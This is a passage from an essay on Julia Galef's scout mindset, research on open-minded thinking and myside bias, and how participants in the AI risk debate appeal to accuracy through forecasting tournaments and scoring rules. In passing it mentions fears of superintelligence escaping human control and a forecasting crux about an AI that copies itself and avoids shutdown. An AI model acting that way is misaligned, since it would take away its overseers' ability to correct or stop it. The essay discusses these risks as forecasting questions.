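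A person can be loyal to a cause and still want accurate beliefs about how to serve it. The Humane League, an animal rights group, used to picket laboratories. When it evaluated these protests, it found that they rarely worked and saved few animals when they did. It switched to pressing agricultural companies to treat livestock better, which helped far more animals.

### The techniques

Several of Galef's techniques are thought experiments. In each, a person imagines changing one feature of a situation that shouldn't affect their judgment, then checks whether it does.

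| Test | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective sceptic | How credible would I find this evidence if it supported the other side? | A supporter of the death penalty finds fault with a study showing no deterrent effect, then imagines that the same study had found one |
| Double standard | Would I judge another person or group this way? | A Republican excusing a Republican's scandal imagines a Democrat in the same scandal |
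| Outsider | What would someone do who had just been dropped into my situation? | A student with years invested in a degree asks whether a newcomer would finish it |
| Conformity | Would I still think this if other people stopped thinking it? | An employee who likes the boss's project imagines that the boss opposes it |
| Status quo | Would I choose my current situation if it weren't already in place? | An American who likes miles imagines a metric America considering a switch to miles |

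The selective sceptic test is almost exactly the question that removed the double standard in the 1984 capital punishment experiment, so it has direct experimental support. The double standard test applies the same question to people instead of studies, and similar reasoning probably supports it. The other tests apply the idea to different biases, and Galef supports them mainly with examples.

Someone who fails the selective sceptic test is not necessarily biased, because prior beliefs can justify treating evidence differently. Alexander, for example, would believe a friend who reported seeing a coyote in the Californian hills but doubt one who reported a polar bear.

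In the 1984 experiment, the researchers put the question to people at the right moment, but Galef's readers have to remember to ask it themselves. Smus suspects this is the hardest part of her advice. Alexander uses these tests, but he says that when he read about a Harvard conference on the risks of home schooling, he had about twenty angry thoughts about getting revenge on Harvard before he remembered that he believes in letting people debate views he dislikes. Kunda's condition that people must be able to call up the better method applies here, and Galef recommends a habit partly as a way to meet it.

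Another technique, the equivalent bet, helps people find out how sure they are. Galef credits it to Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement. Suppose a homeowner says her builder will surely finish by June. She imagines two ways to win $1,000: betting that the builder will be late, or betting that she will draw the only black ball from a jar. The prize is the same either way, so only the probabilities should influence her choice. With ten balls in the jar, she would rather bet on a delay, so she must think the chance of one is above 10 per cent. With two balls, she prefers the jar, so she thinks the chance is below 50 per cent. With four, she prefers to bet on a delay, and with three she can't decide. She therefore puts the chance of a delay at about one in three, which means she was only about 67 per cent sure the builder would finish on time. The method shows how sure she is, but not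 whether her belief is accurate.

In the ideological Turing test, people try to explain an opposing view so well that listeners cannot tell them from someone who holds it. According to one reader's summary of *The Scout Mindset*, Galef took this idea from Caplan and the advice to keep one's identity small from the essayist Paul Graham. People who treat few opinions as part of who they are should find it easier to give one up. Smus objects that a person's background and commitments often let them notice things others miss.

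Galef does encourage one identity, that of a scout. Her examples include Bethany Brookshire, a scientist who complained in a widely shared post that men addressed her as "Ms." in emails while women wrote "Dr." Brookshire then checked her old messages, found that men were more likely than women to use "Dr.", and published a correction. Galef thinks people like this can admit mistakes because being obstinate would hurt their self-image more. Alexander likens her method to peer pressure, since readers meet so many admirable people who changed their minds that they want to join them. It may work, but Galef chose these people because they had changed their minds, so her examples don't show how often people who think of themselves as scouts fail to notice their errors.

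### Does an open-minded disposition reduce bias?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether adopting a scout mindset makes people less biased. *Developing a psychological scale to measure scout mindset*, a small pilot posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected 102 responses to two new questionnaires from Cambridge undergraduates and from parents on Facebook. The students scored higher on both, which the author took as a sign that the questionnaires might work. But the students would probably also have scored higher on a test of education or verbal ability, and the author agrees that the scales need much more checking.

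Psychologists have long studied a very similar disposition, which Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s. It is a willingness to consider other views, look for evidence against one's own and put off a conclusion. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Skeptic's *Julia Galef — The Scout Mindset* quotes this statement as one that people with a soldier mindset tend to accept.

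People who score high on actively open-minded thinking reason better in many respects. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, review 25 years of research in which high scorers did better on problems about probability, sample size and the quality of arguments, often even after researchers controlled for intelligence. High scorers were also less superstitious. The correlations in the later studies were between −0.38 and −0.59, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. These findings support Galef's claim that such attitudes predict good judgment.

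The results are much less encouraging for myside bias, the tendency to search for and interpret evidence in favour of what one wants to be true. In a 2003 study, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and open-minded people did so just as much as others. A 2007 study tested whether two thinking dispositions were related to bias in producing arguments and in judging evidence, and found no significant relationship in any of the four comparisons. Kahan and Corbin found in 2016 that liberals and conservatives who scored high on open-mindedness disagreed about climate change more than those who scored low. A later study did not replicate that finding, but it did not find that open-mindedness reduced the disagreement either.

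Stanovich and Toplak find this embarrassing, because avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of actively open-minded thinking. They suggest that people who agree beliefs should change with the evidence may be imagining a belief they could easily give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. Galef noted on Mindscape that the questionnaire measures how people think one should reason, not how they do, so she could answer that a true scout would be less biased. But Stanovich and Toplak also report that someone who is very biased on one topic is often not very biased on another, while some beliefs produce strong bias in most people who hold them. If so, a general habit may be less useful than learning which of one's own convictions need the tests most.

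Stanovich and Toplak later got a more favourable result. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, they asked Americans about nine doubtful or disputed claims chosen to appeal to liberals, such as that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the 2024 attempt on his life. Liberals found this claim more believable than conservatives did (a correlation of 0.34). People who scored higher on open-mindedness tended to be liberal, yet they were less likely to believe it (−0.15). They were significantly more likely to reject five of the nine claims and not significantly more likely to accept any. But they may just be wary of sweeping claims. The study did not test whether they judged the same evidence differently depending on which side it helped.

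### Can a group use one-sided reasoners?

Galef mostly considers what is good for an individual. Kling suspects that groups benefit from loyalty, because a society that tolerates every kind of dissent could lose out to one that demands sacrifice. Another objection is that soldier mindset may help a group find the truth. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to judge their attempts to persuade. Mercier explains in Discover's *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?* that bias can then divide the labour within a group. Each member finds the case for one option, which is easier than working through every option alone, and the group compares the results. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) reports a study Mercier and Sperber draw on, in which people got about 10 per cent of the answers right on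 a hard logic test when working alone and 80 per cent in groups.

This division of labour works only if people judge one another's arguments more fairly than they produce their own. They may do so in logic, where a correct answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it. But in the 1979 capital punishment experiment, people were biased in judging studies that others had produced. *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, a philosophical critique, also disputes the evolutionary argument by denying that people benefit from persuading others of whatever they themselves already believe.

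*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) uses a computer simulation to show that stubbornness can help even when nobody argues. Simulated agents try to find out which of two slot machine arms pays more often. Arm A pays 49.9 per cent of the time and arm B 50 per cent. In each round, every agent pulls the arm it currently rates higher 1,000 times and shares the results. In 1,000 pulls, B pays on average only once more than A, but chance routinely moves the count by about 16, so early results can easily mislead the agents. If they all come to prefer A, the group stops testing B and never discovers its mistake.

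Gabriel and O'Connor add bias by having agents sometimes ignore other agents' results. An agent calculates the probability λ of a result given its current beliefs, and accepts the result with probability λ^t, where t is the strength of the bias. At t = 0, it accepts every result. If λ is 0.1, it accepts the result 56 per cent of the time at t = 0.25 and 32 per cent at t = 0.5. Groups with more bias settled on the better arm more often across the range of t they tested, from 0 to 0.75. Agents who preferred B did not give it up after a few bad results, so the group kept testing both arms for longer.

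But bias slowed some groups down. All the unbiased groups reached agreement within 10,000 rounds, while some of the most biased groups needed about three times as many. In another version, agents always rejected unlikely results instead of occasionally accepting them. Some groups then split permanently, with the agents who preferred A ignoring the data that could have corrected them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar danger in his own model. According to a summary of his LSE talk, groups of biased scientists can outperform unbiased ones, but small changes in how the group is organised can make them perform terribly.

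The simulated agents also share all their results honestly, including those that count against the option they prefer. Human advocates often leave such results out, and Gabriel and O'Connor do not claim that their finding carries over to real groups. In the model, the group benefits from continuing to test both options, and Gabriel and O'Connor cite other work in which groups kept exploring alternatives by communicating less or searching in different ways. A team of scouts could also keep exploring by agreeing that some members will work on an option they currently think is worse.

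## Appeals to accuracy over loyalty in the dispute about AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of AI often urge one another to care less about their side and more about the truth. The sides differ mainly over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. Some expect it to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, and want to stop or delay it. Others think somebody will build it regardless and want a careful company or country to build it first. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster, and sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near or would be so deadly.

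By late 2026, calls for delay were coming from well beyond activists. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), even leaders of AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of helping China. In the poll described there, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. People in both parties shared the worry, and few people thought either party would handle AI better.

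A party divide may be forming over China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to risk falling behind other countries to prevent this, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. Still, the three disputes below mostly involve loyalty to employers, friends and intellectual communities rather than to parties.

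### Numbers in place of labels

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked at a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that people arguing on Twitter were sorting one another into tribes of "doomers" and accelerationists. He asked for concrete claims and probabilities instead, and made a form for people to fill in and share. He put his own answers behind a separate link and warned that reading them first might anchor people's estimates.

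Labels can hide large differences of opinion. Two people who both accept the name "doomer" might put the chance of catastrophe at 15 and 95 per cent, which would make the first much closer to an optimist who says 5 per cent than to the second. Having people write their estimates on a form reveals these differences without requiring anyone to become more fair-minded. But nobody checks the answers, so people can still pick a number to show which side they are on, as partisans do in surveys that don't pay for correct answers.

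A single number can also hide how little a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and recommends stating both the lowest and highest probabilities. Bensinger's form could include a second box for this, so the objection applies to single probabilities, not to his wish for precise claims.

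### Can a scout also fight?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In November 2024 she objected to how some readers had interpreted Galef's book. She had met people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, who thought AI might destroy the world but feared that campaigning against it would ruin their judgment. Some were afraid of being photographed next to a sign that lacked nuance.

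Elmore answered that armies send out scouts to win battles, and that a scout whose commander ignores her report should fight to be heard. She compared campaigners to insecticide-treated malaria nets, arguing that planners should deal with foreseeable problems beforehand and then commit fully to the work. Elmore said she had been a scout while designing her group's campaigns, an officer while planning a protest and a soldier while attending it. She thought doing all these jobs had improved her picture of the world.

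Elmore used "soldier" in a different sense from Galef. Galef's soldier defends a belief against evidence, whereas Elmore's acts on a belief, and people can do that while staying willing to give the belief up. The Humane League, for example, campaigned hard and still dropped a tactic that didn't work. But arguing for a cause may affect what the advocate believes, as it did in some of the experiments Kunda reviewed. Elmore's impression that her judgment was still sound is weak evidence that it was, because people who weigh evidence unfairly usually think they are being fair.

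One commenter replied that other people had scouted just as carefully and concluded that a pause might backfire. It could let China take the lead, or drive companies to countries with weaker safeguards. Computing power might accumulate during the pause, causing a sudden jump in progress once it ended. The commenter added that a badly run campaign can be worse than none, and that loud campaigning might turn AI into a partisan issue before the risks were clear.

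Elmore had called the case for more time a "no-brainer" that did not require a very accurate map. That would be true if a pause were a good idea on every plausible view of the risks, but this critic denied that it was. They therefore disagree mostly about what a pause would do, and neither could settle that by adopting a better attitude.

Other replies supported her. An animal campaigner said that some of the most determined soldiers they knew were also the scouts they most admired, because campaigners have to keep revising their plans. Several people admitted that protesting felt embarrassing or low-status. Galef lists protecting one's image among the motives for the soldier mindset, so some of those who stayed away from protests in the name of accuracy may have had a directional goal too.

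### Which side are you on?

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark asked people in AI safety which of two camps they belonged to. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, arguing that somebody will build it anyway. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. Tegmark was promoting a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public supported building it.

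Tegmark had a good reason for drawing the line there. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as did many people who wanted to stop them. When Tegmark invited the chief executives of the leading American AI companies to sign the new statement, none did. He thought politicians saw only people for and against AI, and so overlooked a disagreement among people who all said they feared it.

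Critics objected that the question asked people to choose an identity instead of asking whether they supported a particular policy. One said he agreed with parts of both camps. He wanted global coordination, but also safety research in case coordination failed, and he didn't think a fairly responsible company should stop on its own. A commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI declined to sign because "superintelligence" had no agreed definition and a ban might push development into secrecy. Another argued that cautious people have the better arguments but are outnumbered, so they would do better in a discussion than in a fight. He pointed to the United States, where climate change became a test of party identity and doubts about it grew even as the evidence improved.

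Tegmark's defenders thought politeness was hiding a real conflict. One said that calling Camp A's position a "nuanced view" was like saying that statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer had a nuanced view. Another thought the statement ended a confused alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people building it. On this view, some participants are not trying to find out who is right, and treating them as if they were gives them an advantage.

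*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from the same month, replaces the camps with plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. One person can support both. Its author believes that Plan 2 receives far more money, so even someone with more hope for Plan 2 might think extra effort would achieve more in Plan 1. A commenter pointed out that the plans can still conflict, since people who have given up on stopping the race and expect safety to be manageable have a reason to go faster.

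The reply also again separates sincere supporters of Plan 2 from others who want status and have talked themselves into believing that they must build superintelligence first. In the comments, someone listed ten biases that could draw people to Plan 2, including a desire for wealth, for importance and for not looking weird in front of friends. All ten count against supporters of Plan 2, but one could easily write a similar list for pessimists, who also care what their friends think. The same commenter described conversations in which one person rightly detects wishful thinking in the other, who rightly answers that it hasn't affected the argument they are discussing.

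Another participant wanted a stricter standard, under which anyone who says that safe superintelligence is achievable would have to answer strong technical criticism in public. The reply was that the two sides disagree about which criticisms are strong and who has a good record of understanding the subject.

### Attitude, format and procedure

People who appeal to accuracy in these disputes may be asking for quite different things. Those who tell others to be scouts want a better attitude, which is hard to check and which most people think they already have. Bensinger's form and the rewording of camps as plans change the format in which people state their views. A format can show where two people differ, but it doesn't give them a reason to answer honestly or a way to find out who is right. For that, opponents need a procedure in which they agree on questions, examine each other's reasons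 and have someone score their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has tried to build such a procedure. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, yet neither group changed the other's views much.

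Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts.

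Both groups estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, while their mean fell.

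Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. They paid participants by the hour, so the study shows the effect of extended discussion, not of paying people for being right. The sample was also tiny, and staff at the project's funder had recommended many of the concerned participants.

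The groups were closer on some questions than their labels suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and concerned participants 40 per cent, that AI would do humanity severe damage within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues cite Kunda and mention motivated reasoning as one possible influence. However, people who all want the truth can also disagree this much if they trust different kinds of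 evidence.

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, yet the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a question about as informative as the better ones they found with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks a warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41 per cent, so either answer would leave her far from 20 per cent. Even a useful crux moves her so little because, if she is consistent, the average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current 1 per cent.

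### What events have settled so far

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. For example, superforecasters had put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the less accurate ones.

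These results are some evidence against the sceptics' view of the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence on whether fast progress would be deadly. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speed using later data. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd also reports his own errors, including a forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

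Events have since changed people's minds more than the eight weeks of argument did. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. This fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that demonstrations would persuade them where theory had not. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 per cent among experts.

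*AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that it will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the two writing teams searched, without any scoring, for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement, including that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human values, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. The teams still disagree about whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence or run into limits in the outside world, and they planned to develop measurements that could distinguish the two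 outcomes.

Policymakers benefit from knowing what such different thinkers both support, but two sides can agree on a forecast and both be wrong. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Todd notes that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

An accuracy incentive works because a forecaster expects to do better by being honest. Suppose she states a probability p and receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so she does best to state what she believes. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to receive the first penalty. Only (1 − q)p² remains, which is smallest when p is zero, so even a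 forecaster who believes the risk is 20 per cent would do best to say it is zero.

The two sides could try a loan instead. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays more in 25 years if humanity is still around. If ordinary investments earn 5 per cent a year, the sceptic will want about $339 back. A borrower who sees a 20 per cent chance of extinction before then should be willing to promise up to $423, since she may never have to pay. Both can gain from such a deal, but $423 is an interest rate of only 5.9 per cent. Even a large disagreement about extinction therefore changes the rate by less than one percentage point, which doubts about whether the borrower will repay could easily outweigh.

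Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle much either. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent gives it 99.88 per cent. Survival is about 1.25 times as likely under the lower estimate of risk, so if humanity survives, an observer who began with even odds between the two should end up only 56 per cent confident that the lower estimate was better.

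Forecasters can ask about milder disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's recent surveys define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, which would leave most people alive to see how the forecasts turned out. They would still have to wait decades. To get a result sooner, organisers can score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, but this rewards knowing what the group thinks, which may be wrong. It can also mislead readers. The institute asked its panel one such question and at first reported the answers as probabilities of the events. It corrected the report after a critic objected, according to the discussion beneath the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

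AI models can now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2 per cent among the institute's experts. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to less conventional ones. Extinction is an especially hard case because there are no past examples on which to score the models.
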